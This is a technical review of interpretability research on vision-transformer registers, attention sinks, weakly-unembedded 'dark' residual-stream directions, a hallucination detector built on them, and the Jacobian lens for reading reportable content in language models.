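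*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) argues that registers may remove high norms without fixing the underlying problem. The paper measured how often the patch whose final state was most similar to the class token, which summarizes the image, lay on the main object. It did in 68.4% of images for a convolutional network, which has no attention, but in only 42.7% for a vision transformer. Adding registers removed the high norms, but the figure was still only 41.5%. DINO, which has no high-norm patches, scored 45.3%. Background patches can therefore resemble the class token without having unusually high norms, and a search for extreme norms would miss them.

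Shi, Yu and Yang argue that the cause is training on whole-image labels combined with unrestricted attention. When they limited attention to small windows in every layer of a small model, the share of images in which the best match lay on the object rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%.

### The neurons behind the outliers

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* that a small set of neurons produces the high norms. In a version of OpenCLIP, the high-norm states appeared after the MLP in layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at the affected patches. They ranked neurons in the layers leading up to this point by average activation at high-norm patches and called the top ten "register neurons".

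To test the register neurons, Jiang and colleagues copied each one's highest activation in an image to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the class token's attention both moved to the chosen patch. Editing random neurons did not have this effect, even when they were set to the register neurons' activation values.

The team then moved the activity outside the image, to an extra token that starts as a vector of zeros. This gives an existing model a register without retraining. With a DINOv2 model, LOST's success rate rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a version trained with registers. A probe on the new token identified ImageNet categories with 84.5% accuracy, matching a probe on the original high-norm patches.

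Another test confirmed that high-norm patches lose their local content. An attacker can make CLIP, a model that matches images with text, misclassify an object by adding a misleading word to the photograph. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto the patches that showed the word, the attack's success rate fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Blanking out the word's pixels reduced it to 7.6%.

Setting the register neurons to zero without moving their activity elsewhere reduced OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. Giving each attention head an extra fixed key and value, averaged over 1,000 images, restored accuracy to 71.3%. This task therefore required an extra target for attention, but that target could be the same for every image.

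### Whether the model uses what registers hold

In their study of massive activations, Sun, Chen and colleagues similarly concluded that trained registers act as constant biases. When they replaced every register at the output of every layer with its average over 10,000 images, accuracy stayed at 87.0% in the largest DINOv2 model and changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in three smaller ones.

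*Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) gives evidence that registers also carry information about the image. In the largest DINOv2 model, the states of the register with the largest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 across different images. A few extreme coordinates dominate this figure, as rogue dimensions do in language models, so it does not show that the states are constant.

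Register states with a similarity of 0.9989 between images can still carry image-specific content. Suppose each state is the sum of a constant vector c and a perpendicular part v that varies independently between images. The similarity is then about ‖c‖²/(‖c‖² + ‖v‖²), so v is about 3% as long as c. This register is about ten times as long as other tokens, so its varying part would be about a third as long as an ordinary token's entire state. LayerNorm also scales down the register's extreme coordinates before attention reads it.

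Lappe and Giese then let the class token attend only to patches or only to registers in its last attention step. In the two smaller models, the similarities between images computed from patches alone almost perfectly matched those from the full output. In the largest model, registers alone gave a closer match than patches alone. The comparison subtracts the average over all images, so a contribution that is the same for every image could not produce this result.

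The two findings are compatible if the information in registers is redundant. With the registers fixed, the class token can still gather information from the patches in earlier layers. Lappe and Giese's comparison leaves out this route because it excludes the class token's own residual stream. Baxevanakis and colleagues found further signs of redundancy. A classifier that already used the class token and the average patch gained almost nothing from the registers.

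Swap tests also suggest that much of what sinks contribute is constant across images. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* describes image models in which some sinks add a substantial shared vector to other tokens. Replacing a sink's value vector with a sink's value vector from another image changed the final patch states much less than replacing it with an ordinary token's. In a model with registers, however, most sinks had very short value vectors, so they mainly gave heads a way to add almost nothing to other tokens.

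A model can learn to rely on registers for detailed information. In *Acting Through Registers* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a video model processes a robot's camera images and a second model chooses the robot's movements. The robot succeeded in 61.1% of trials when the second model received only four registers from the video model, compared with 58.1% when it received all 98 patch tokens instead, so the registers must have carried information about the scene. This result required an additional training objective that kept the patch tokens predictive of the image. Without that objective, adding eight registers alongside the patches raised success only from 53.6% to 54.2%. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) also uses registers for an explicit task, exchanging information between several images.

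### Counterparts in language models

In an ordinary language model, a register at the start of a text can serve as an attention sink but not as a summary, because it cannot attend to later tokens. Diffusion language models, which fill in masked words, don't have this restriction because they can attend in both directions. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that the sinks in these models move during generation, and that adding one stable sink token improves performance. The sinks have unusually short value vectors, which again suggests that they serve idle attention heads more than they store information.

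A common word or punctuation mark later in the text is the closer counterpart to a high-norm patch. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) measured how well the preceding text could be reconstructed from a single token's states. Reconstruction worked best from determiners (words such as "the"), prepositions and punctuation, and worst from nouns and adjectives.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) tested whether a model uses such information. Pythia-2.8B read short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, then predicted how one of them would feel at a party. The experimenters replaced value vectors with those from a story with the preferences reversed, while holding the attention weights fixed:

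| Replaced values | Change in the logit difference between the two answers |
|---|---|
| Phrases such as "John hates parties", without the comma | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |
| Both | −75% |

The comma after a phrase mattered about as much as the phrase itself. In a version with full stops, the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of the phrase when the question followed directly, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens came before the question. On real film reviews that the model had classified correctly, replacing every comma's state with the average comma state reduced accuracy from 100% to 81%.

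Models vary in how much they depend on punctuation. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-2 could still answer questions when the experimenters zeroed almost everything except full stops and question marks in its later layers. Zeroing only those marks severely reduced performance. In Gemma, no layer showed both effects.

| | High-norm patches and registers | BOS token in a language model | Punctuation in a language model |
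|---|---|---|---|
| Does the content vary with the input? | yes, alongside a large constant part | no | yes |
| Does the model use it? | the constant part clearly; the varying part matters little for classification but can matter in models trained to use it | yes, as a sink | yes, for sentiment in Pythia-2.8B |
| Is there an unembedding? | no | yes | yes |

An image encoder without a vocabulary has no unembedding, so its registers cannot be dark in the sense defined for language models. Some image models end in a classifier with one row per category, but they discard the registers before that step. The nearest parallel is the null space of the value projection. Darcet and colleagues suggested that OpenCLIP's high-norm outliers lie there, because on visual inspection these patches stood out in maps of the keys and queries but not of the values. This would let a token attract attention without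 passing on its largest component.

The sentiment experiments identified a specific direction in a language model's residual stream, so one could compare that direction with W_U and compute how much of it lies in the dark subspace.

The link between registers and dark subspaces is therefore an analogy about spare capacity. Registers and background patches are spare positions in a sequence, while a dark subspace consists of weakly read directions at every position. The image experiments show that trained networks repurpose low-information positions to hold global information, even when the training objective doesn't explicitly require it.

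## What dark directions carry at ordinary tokens

At the BOS token, the dark component is the same for every input. At later tokens it varies with the text, so it could carry information about what came before. Kuleshova and colleagues tested whether models use this information. They left the first token untouched in every experiment to keep the attention sink intact. They found that Qwen3-8B needs its dark components to copy earlier text and to follow a passage in the prompt, and that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does too, to a lesser extent.

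### Copying random sequences

The copying test used 128 sequences of 64 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once. Because the tokens are random, a model can predict the second copy only by finding each token's earlier occurrence and repeating what followed it. Both models normally do this almost perfectly.

Kuleshova and colleagues then ran a swap test. Each state h kept its visible part h_v and received the dark part h′_d from the same position in another sequence, with the total rescaled to the original length:

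ĥ = ‖h‖ (h_v + h′_d) / ‖h_v + h′_d‖

They made the dark swaps in four consecutive layers at a time. In Qwen3-8B, copying accuracy fell by up to 95%, nearly to zero, in windows starting at layers 4 to 20. Llama's accuracy fell less, though dark swaps impaired copying in every window they reported. They excluded the first and last four layers, where the swap could damage prediction in general. In Llama's final layer, the dark share is 0.58 and the dark part accounts for 25% of the length of the logit vector. In Qwen's final layer, the figures are 0.77 and 11%.

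A swap could also ruin copying simply by damaging the model. On four collections of ordinary text, though, the average loss stayed close to normal in most windows and below that of a smaller model from the same family. As a more direct test, the team measured how much the dark swap in each window raised the loss on Wikipedia text. They then looked for a band of directions in the middle of the spectrum whose swap raised that loss by the same amount, to within 0.01. When they swapped this band instead, copying in Qwen3-8B stayed largely intact.

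In layers 16 to 19 of Qwen3-8B, the control replaced 3,690 of the 4,096 directions, leaving only the top 201 and the dark 205. Little of what copying requires at that depth can therefore lie in the middle of the spectrum. In layers 8 to 11 and 20 to 23, the control had only 205 directions, as many as the dark subspace.

The experiment does not identify what the dark components contain. Induction heads use a label at each earlier position that identifies the token before it. If an early layer stores this label in the dark subspace, swapping the dark components attaches the wrong label and the head finds no match. The dark components could instead hold the copied token, or a general signal that the text is repeating. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) reports that a model's states contain a separate 64-dimensional subspace for repetition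 and a 32-dimensional one for longer-range context such as the topic. Comparing these subspaces with W_U would show how dark they are.

### Following a passage against memory

Copying random tokens is an artificial task, so Kuleshova and colleagues also used questions paired with passages that contradict common knowledge. In one example from the NQ-Swap dataset, the passage names Gyanendra of Nepal, instead of Paul Hogan, as the actor who played Crocodile Dundee. The model counts as following the passage if its average loss per token is lower on the passage's answer than on the answer it gives without the passage. ConflictQA, a second dataset, works the same way. For comparison, three sets of yes/no questions without a passage, such as "Is the city of Tokyo in Japan?", tested recall of stored facts.

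Natural texts differ in length, so the team shuffled the dark components among positions within each text instead of exchanging them between texts. As a control, they shuffled a loss-matched middle band. The table shows the share of questions on which the model preferred the target answer when the shuffle was applied in layers 20 to 23.

| Test | Qwen3-8B: normal | Control | Dark | Llama-3.1-8B: normal | Control | Dark |
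|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (passage) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| ConflictQA (passage) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Cities (memory) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sports (memory) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Celebrity (memory) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

A score of 0.22 means that Qwen3-8B preferred the remembered answer in 78% of cases. The shuffle lowered the loss on that answer by almost the same amount as the loss on a plausible name found in neither the passage nor memory, so it did not strengthen memory in particular. The model seems to lose information from the passage and default to plausible answers. For example, Paul Hogan is more plausible as an actor than a king of Nepal is.

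The effect does not depend on the exact 5% cut. Shuffling only the darkest 32 directions of Qwen3-8B lowered its NQ-Swap score from 0.88 to 0.76. Shuffling 64 lowered it to 0.63, and shuffling 128 lowered it to 0.37. Over this range, the score fell by about the same amount for each added direction, so the information appears to be spread across the band rather than concentrated in its few near-zero directions.

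### Why average loss missed the effect

Cancedda swapped dark components at ordinary tokens in Llama 2 and saw no sharp rise in loss, so he concluded that their main role is to support attention sinks. The newer swaps also left the average loss nearly unchanged in most windows, which means the two sets of measurements agree more closely than the conclusions drawn from them.

Average loss can barely change even when a few predictions get much worse. Suppose a model can predict 2% of the tokens in ordinary text only by looking far back, and a swap adds 3 to the loss on each of them. The average loss then rises by only 0.06. In the repeated half of a random sequence, every token depends on looking far back, so the same swap can make accuracy drop sharply. Cancedda's texts were also short, so they offered little distant context to use.

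The number of layers may also matter. Cancedda intervened after one layer, and a model can sometimes recover from a single disturbance. In a 2026 post on the geometry of the residual stream, Guda describes rotating a state's highest-variance directions by more than 90 degrees at a single early layer. In models without separate expert blocks, that component was back within about a degree of its normal orientation by the next-to-last layer. Swapping at four consecutive layers gives the model less opportunity to recover.

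The two studies' findings are therefore compatible. The sink at BOS accounts for most of the dark subspace's effect on average loss, while dark components at other tokens matter for predictions that depend on the context. But the studies used different models, and nobody has run the copying test on Llama 2 to confirm this.

### The weaker effect in Llama

In Llama-3.1-8B, the NQ-Swap score fell furthest when the shuffle covered layers 16 to 19, from 0.83 to 0.54, compared with 0.88 for the control. The ConflictQA score never fell below 0.89, possibly because its passages often repeat the false answer several times. The shuffle reduced copying in both models, but copying failed almost completely only in Qwen3-8B.

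Qwen's larger dark share may explain part of the difference, because replacing a larger component changes the state more. The rescaling step also weakens visible information when the incoming dark part is longer than the one it replaces, so the intervention changes more than dark information. For example, a state with a visible part of length 8 and a dark part of length 6 has a total length of 10. If it receives a dark part of length 15 from another token, the total becomes 17, and rescaling it to 10 cuts the visible part to 4.7. Giving each incoming dark part the length of the one it replaces would remove this problem.

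The loss-matched control does not fully correct for it, because two swaps can damage average prediction equally while changing the state by very different amounts. Xu found that variation in the states just before the final one is concentrated at both ends of W_U's spectrum. The lowest band held 1.5 to 6.6 times its proportional share of the variance and the top band 1.3 to 3.4 times, while the bands between them held about their share or less. A middle band therefore needs many directions to do the same damage, and the Qwen control had 2,648 in the passage test at layers 20 to 23.

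Damage spread over so many directions can also affect different abilities. In layers 16 to 19, the control shuffle reduced Qwen's scores on the three memory tests to between 0.55 and 0.63, close to guessing, while the dark shuffle left them at 0.92 or above. The dark effect is clearly more selective than the control's, but Kuleshova and colleagues didn't test either of two better comparisons, a top band of 205 directions or the 205 directions just above the dark cut.

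Besides testing recall, the memory tests are shorter than the passage tests, have no passage and require only a yes or no. A shuffle has fewer positions to mix up in a seven-word question than in a long paragraph. Asking the model to name an actor from memory, after an irrelevant passage of similar length, would separate these factors. However, the model can answer the Tokyo question only by combining "Tokyo" and "Japan", which are at different positions. It can still answer it after the dark shuffle, so not all movement of information between tokens depends on dark components at those layers.

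The swaps might change the answer without any further movement of information between tokens. They changed the last position as well as the passage, and whatever they inserted at the last position could reach W_U directly unless a later layer removed it. Xu showed that replacing the dark part of the final state often changes the top token. But Llama's dark part contributes more to the logits than Qwen's, and the swap affected Llama less, which suggests that this isn't the main explanation. Swapping dark components only at passage tokens would settle this, because any effect on the answer would then have to pass through attention.

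### Turning the dark component up and down

Swapping replaces information, but one can also keep each state's own dark part and change its size. Kuleshova and colleagues did this in layers 20 to 23 by setting

ĥ ∝ (1 + α) h_d + (1 − α) h_v

and rescaling the result to the original length. Exchanging the two factors shrinks the dark part instead. With α = 0.2, a state with a dark share of 0.40 ends up with a share of 0.55 after amplification and 0.28 after shrinking.

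Amplification made both models follow the passage more often, and shrinking made them follow it less often. In Qwen3-8B, the gain persisted as α increased. In Llama, it peaked around 0.2 and then declined, perhaps because larger changes produced states the model had never encountered.

Increasing the dark part always shrinks the visible part, so weakening visible information could also explain the result. The control, which scaled a middle band the same way, partly addresses this objection. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-8B, but in Llama, amplifying the middle band made the model follow the passage less often. That amplification also shrinks the dark part, so we would expect this drop if the dark part helps the model use the passage.

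### A hallucination detector based on the dark share

If a larger dark share makes a model rely more on the context, a small share could warn that it is ignoring its source. DarkLens, the detector that Kuleshova and colleagues built on this idea, looks for faithfulness hallucinations, which are claims that the supplied text does not support. It gives each generated token t the score

H(t) = Σ_l J_l(t) − β s(t)

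Here s(t) is the dark share at one chosen layer. J_l measures how much the MLP in layer l changes the logit lens prediction, which is a sign that the model is drawing on stored knowledge. The weight β and the layers come from a small labelled validation set. A response's score is the average of its token scores, and a high score suggests a hallucination.

The team measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5. On questions from MS MARCO, DarkLens reached 0.71 to 0.77 in three models, compared with 0.63 to 0.72 for ReDeEP, an earlier method that also needs the attention weights. DarkLens scored 0.58 to 0.66 on summaries of news articles and 0.65 to 0.71 on one-sentence summaries from the XSum dataset.

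The dark share alone does most of the work in five of the six cases below.

| Dataset | Model | MLP score alone | Dark share alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| MS MARCO | Llama 2 7B | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| MS MARCO | Llama 2 13B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| XSum | Qwen3-8B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| XSum | Gemma 3 4B | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| XSum | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

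The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, where the swaps also had less effect. The detector's advantage over simpler methods is often small. On MS MARCO, the probabilities Mistral-7B assigned to its own output already gave a score of 0.75, and the standard deviations of DarkLens's scores range from 0.02 to 0.07.

Replacing the dark subspace with 64 middle directions or 64 random ones brought performance close to guessing, so an arbitrary small projection is not enough. This comparison is a weaker test of whether the dark directions are special, because a random subspace mixes all kinds of information and its share of that information varies mostly by chance, and because the highest-variance directions might also work.

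The detector also gives only a single number. A low share may accompany hallucinations for reasons unrelated to the passage, such as differences in length or wording between faithful and invented answers. The swap experiments make a causal link plausible but do not establish it for these summaries and answers. Even a perfect faithfulness detector would not flag a false statement that the source contains.

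### Attention writes that avoid the answer

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) asks why most of what a model writes to its stream has so little to do with the next token. The experiments used models with 125 million parameters and 12 layers, built like GPT-2 Small and trained from scratch. Only five of nine training runs produced a usable model, and the main measurements are averages over those five.

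For each attention or MLP block, Oskin passed its output w through the final normalisation and W_U and measured the angle θ between the resulting scores and the model's final logits z:

cos θ = (W_U LN(w) · z) / (‖W_U LN(w)‖ ‖z‖)

An angle of 0 degrees means that a block's output points directly towards the final prediction. Attention outputs stayed between 75 and 96 degrees at every layer. The angle of MLP outputs stayed near 85 degrees until the last four layers, then fell to about 55.

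Oskin's explanation starts from the fact that attention averages vectors from different tokens. In "She poured the milk", the state at "poured" may be predicting "the", while the state at "the" is predicting a drink. If the value vectors carried these predictions, attention would mix them into the prediction at "milk", where neither belongs. Keeping predictions out of the value vectors would avoid this.

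To test this, Oskin rotated the value vectors slightly towards the output and compared the rise in loss with the rise from a random rotation of the same size. A second version applied the same rotations but removed the averaging, so each token kept only its own value.

| Turn | Damage relative to a random turn, with mixing | Without mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 64 times (38 to 82 across models) | 1.05 times |
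| 20° | 84 times (71 to 107) | 1.14 times |
| 40° | 16 times | not given |

The ratio falls at 40 degrees because a turn that large does serious damage in any direction. The comparison without mixing is the most important result, because turning the values towards the output was harmful only when tokens exchanged them. However, removing the averaging from attention is a drastic change, and if it already leaves a model performing badly, a small turn in either direction may make little further difference. That would also bring the ratio close to 1.

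### An answer added late

Oskin tested whether the early layers prepare the answer in another direction and the last layers rotate it into place. Each layer only adds to the stream, but a series of additions can amount to a rotation. The rotation that best maps the states at layer 8 to those at layer 11 accounted for only 38% of the change, and 64% of the later state was new material that no rotation of the earlier state could produce. The states also grew 1.74 times longer, whereas a rotation preserves length. When Oskin inserted a rotation between two layers as a check, the method correctly identified it.

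The logit lens results are similar. On average, the final prediction became the top token and stayed there from layer 9.2 onward, though at 39% of positions it did so only in the last layer. The last few MLPs wrote almost all of the answer, and the final MLP alone wrote about a third. Attention contributed almost nothing directly.

These results are consistent with attention gathering information and late MLPs turning it into a prediction, but they do not show that the gathered information is in the dark subspace.

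### Uncorrelated with the answer or invisible

Oskin describes an output at 90 degrees as lying in a subspace that the unembedding discards. This does not follow. The angle compares two sets of token scores, and scores can be large without resembling the final prediction. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final logits | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
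| Scores from one block | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | 3 | 1 | −2 | −2 |

The first two rows are exactly perpendicular, since 3·0 − 1·2 + 1 + 1 = 0. Yet adding the block's scores raises the probability of B from 1.7% to 11.8%, so the block's output does affect the prediction through W_U. We would also expect an angle near 90 degrees for any output unrelated to the answer, because most pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular.

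Oskin's own analysis supports the same conclusion. The parts of the blocks' outputs that do not favour the answer each promote other tokens, and they largely cancel when summed. If W_U discarded these parts, they would have no token scores to cancel. The states in the first half of these models also varied along about 24 effective dimensions, twice as many as GPT-2 Small's effective null space has. The singular values of Oskin's models may differ from GPT-2's, but a null space that small could hardly contain everything that does not favour the answer.

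Directions perpendicular to the predicted token's unembedding row can still determine which token the model predicts. Guda took the unembedding row of the token a model was about to predict and found the highest-variance directions perpendicular to it. Scrambling these directions about 70% of the way through the layers changed the next token in 64% of prompts, averaged over ten instruction-tuned models. Scrambling 12 random directions left the text unchanged for about 23 tokens on average, although Guda notes that this is not a fully clean control. Scrambling the perpendicular directions did not change the state's component along the predicted token's row, so the change in output must have come from the scores of other tokens or from the effect on later layers.

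Oskin's angle therefore doesn't measure darkness. To relate the angle to darkness, one could project the attention outputs onto W_U's singular directions and measure what share falls in the dark ones.

### The insulation hypothesis

Both studies are compatible with the idea that models keep the information they mix across tokens separate from the prediction they are forming. Cancedda began with an early version of this idea, and Oskin calls the effect insulation. The information could stay separate by lying in directions that W_U maps only weakly to the logits, as in the swap experiments, or by having no systematic relation to the answer, as in Oskin's models.

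The evidence so far is indirect. The swaps show that dark components matter for using context, but not that they are dark to protect the prediction. Oskin acknowledges inferring insulation from the damage caused by turning the values. MLP outputs complicate the insulation hypothesis because in the middle layers they are as far from the answer as attention outputs, even though MLPs do not mix tokens. Oskin replies that MLPs write into the same workspace that attention needs to keep clear. That may be true, but it leaves the hypothesis compatible with almost any output that avoids the answer.

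Models normally learn this separation, but training experiments show that they can perform well without it, at least at the scale tested. Oskin added a penalty that pushed every layer's state towards the final prediction. Six of 15 runs produced usable models, with an average perplexity of 19.5, compared with 19.2 for ordinary models. In these six, the MLPs pushed hard towards the answer and attention pushed almost equally hard against it, leaving only a small net effect. Oskin interprets this as a way to keep the prediction from blurring, but it could equally be an awkward solution to an unusual penalty.

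The dark subspace also isolates information imperfectly, because dark directions can still affect the prediction at the final state, as in Xu's experiments. Information stored there in the middle layers would need to be removed or converted before the final state to avoid interfering with the prediction. Yet in the two models Kuleshova and colleagues tested, the dark part makes up more than half of the final state's length.

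Several results would count against the hypothesis:

- Swapping dark components only at passage tokens leaves copying and use of the passage intact.
- A swap of equal length in the top band harms use of the passage just as selectively.
- The heads that carry information from the passage write mostly along directions that W_U reads strongly and that favour plausible next tokens.
- Turning attention values into the dark subspace is as harmful as turning them towards the output.

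Training a model to predict only the last token of each text could test whether insulation causes the separation. Ordinary language models predict the next token at every position, so there are always other predictions for attention to blend in. The test model would have no such predictions to keep apart, so if insulation is the cause, its attention should write much closer to the answer. If its attention outputs stayed near 90 degrees from the answer, protecting the prediction could not be the main reason for the separation.

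## What a model processes but cannot report

Swap tests on dark components show that a model uses them, but not whether it could describe what they hold. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) study which internal content a model can report, mainly using the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, identifies the content that a model could put into words. This content makes up a small part of each state, and the model can do many tasks without it.

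### How the Jacobian lens works

The lens estimates how a small change in an intermediate state would affect the model's output at the current and later positions. Let h_ℓ,t be the state after layer ℓ at position t. A small change in one of its coordinates moves the final state at position t and at every later position t′. The rates of change form a d × d matrix called the Jacobian. Entry (i, j) is the rate at which coordinate i of the final state changes with coordinate j of the intermediate state.

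Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over all source positions, all later positions and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = average over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

This gives one fixed matrix for each layer. To read a state h, they multiply it by J_ℓ, then apply the usual normalisation and the unembedding:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The result is a ranked list of tokens. Each token's J-lens vector is its row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ, and the token's score is the dot product of this vector with h, apart from the rescaling.

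Averaging over many texts separates a concept from its use in any one of them. In a sentence about legs, a "spider" signal may make "eight" more likely, and in a sentence about silk it may make "web" more likely. These effects largely average out, while a general tendency to output "spider" remains.

For Sonnet 4.5, the lens stops one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the last layer specialises in calibrating the prediction, which would fit the entropy neurons found in the last layer of other models.

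### How it differs from the other lenses

Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix turns the J-lens into the logit lens. Unlike the logit lens, the J-lens therefore corrects for the average representational drift between layer ℓ and the end of the network.

The tuned lens also corrects for drift, but it does so with linear maps trained to match the model's final prediction. These maps can use any correlation between an early state and the eventual answer, so the lens may show the answer before the model has computed it. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which extends the J-lens to Mamba models, draws the same contrast between maps computed from derivatives and maps learned from examples.

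One prompt requires the model to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward (Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage of depth). The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but gave meaningless fragments before layer 58.

The J-lens recovered the unspoken step more reliably than either of the other lenses on six sets of prompts where that step was known. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two of the sets. It outperformed both lenses even when its average included as few as ten prompts.

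### The J-space

A vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors can span the entire stream. If they do, every state is a weighted sum of J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space by sparsity. A state is in the J-space if it is a weighted sum of at most k J-lens vectors, with no negative weights, where k is usually 25 or less.

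A two-dimensional example shows how the J-space differs from a subspace. Suppose two J-lens vectors point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and k is 1. The J-space then consists of two rays, one along each vector. The state (3, 4) is on neither ray. Its nearest point in the J-space is (0, 4), which leaves a remainder of (3, 0). That remainder lies along the other J-lens vector, but it counts as outside the J-space component because k allows only one vector. The states (3, 0) and (0, 4) are both in the J-space, but their sum, (3, 4), is not.

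"Outside the J-space" therefore means that a short list of J-lens vectors does not capture the content. Unlike "dark", it doesn't name a separate set of directions. The boundary also depends on k and the vocabulary.

### How much it holds

To measure capacity, Gurnee and colleagues approximated the states with a sum of J-lens vectors, adding vectors until the next one improved the fit no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers (roughly 38 to 92), the median number of vectors was about 25. These vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance in the states beyond what random vectors explained.

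Twenty-five vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the lens at any comma across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two at a single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, the lens soon showed nearly all of them, including those the model had not reached yet. The model was apparently using many related words to represent one category. When the list moved on to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

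### Swapping a concept

The J-lens vectors are computed from effects on the model's output, so by construction they have some link to what it says. Testing whether other directions that encode the same concept also affect its reports would be more informative.

Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each concept without using the J-lens. They recorded the model's state just before it answered "Tell me about [concept]", then subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. The sum of the 16 best-fitting J-lens vectors accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance. This sum is the vector's J-space part, and the remainder is nearly four times as long.

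They then asked the model to choose an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. Before it answered, they replaced the chosen item's vector with another item's, such as soccer's with rugby's. They made all the changes the same size so that the remainder's naturally greater length gave it no advantage. A swap succeeded if the new item reached the model's top five outputs.

A second experiment used questions that require an unstated intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must first work out that the animal is a spider. Swapping the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. To test this systematically, Gurnee and colleagues again built each concept's vector without the lens and split it into two parts. This time they counted a trial as a success if the answer matching the new concept became the top output.

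| What they swapped | Naming an item | Question with an unspoken step |
|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with re-entry to the J-space blocked | 0% | 6% |

For the last row, they held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values at every position and layer, so later layers could no longer read the concept from the remainder and write it back into the J-space. The remainder's effect fell to zero for naming and nearly to zero for the questions, so the effect had depended on this route.

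The naming test uses changes of equal size, so it shows which direction has more effect per unit of length, but in a real state the remainder is much longer. Gurnee and colleagues partly addressed this difference in length in a related experiment, where they added a concept to the model's activations while it read a question about whether someone had planted a thought there. The remainder produced few reports of the concept, even at several times the strength.

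The answers could also have changed because the vectors for an intermediate concept and its answer overlap. For example, the "France" vector might contain part of the "Paris" vector. If so, swapping the countries and swapping the capitals should take effect at about the same depth. Across the test questions, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, which supports the view that the model computes the answer in two steps.

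The results also varied by subject. Swapping one country for another redirected the model's answers about capitals, languages and continents in 42 of 48 trials. None of the 48 swaps between number words worked at normal strength. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens may have the wrong directions for them.

### Why this content is easier to report

The model's weights may explain why J-space content reaches its answers so readily. In the middle layers, the next MLP responded up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions. Some attention heads also copied J-lens vectors between positions with unusual accuracy.

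Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of middle-layer heads that did this best. The model then reported an added concept 9% of the time, down from 54%, while its most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions in ordinary text. Switching off random heads in the same layers did not reduce the reports. These heads therefore seem to matter much more for carrying reportable content than for predicting ordinary text.

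### Tasks that survive without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for tokens already among the model's ten most likely outputs, so that the removal would not block the model's immediate output.

Even when they used the widest band, Sonnet 4.5 performed almost as well as before at:

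- multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark
- picking the odd one out
- finding an answer in a passage
- judging sentiment
- judging whether a sentence is grammatical

Accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero. Performance on trivia, analogies, summaries, translation, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets fell below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model whose J-space was intact. Performance on school mathematics problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it could keep the intermediate results in the text.

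Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that survived as automatic and those that failed as flexible. A simpler description also fits: every task that survived required the model to choose among given options or labels, or copy words from a passage, while most of those that failed required it to produce something the prompt did not contain. This could explain why multiple-choice knowledge questions survived and trivia did not, although both test stored facts. But difficulty in producing words can't be the whole explanation, because the model still continued ordinary text fluently.

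In a more controlled experiment, Gurnee and colleagues kept the text constant and changed only the task. They used eight passages, each in a recognisable language that the text did not name. While the model processed the question about a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. However, it still continued the passage in Spanish and detected when a French sentence had been inserted. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this automatic use of a language to speaking grammatically without thinking about grammar.

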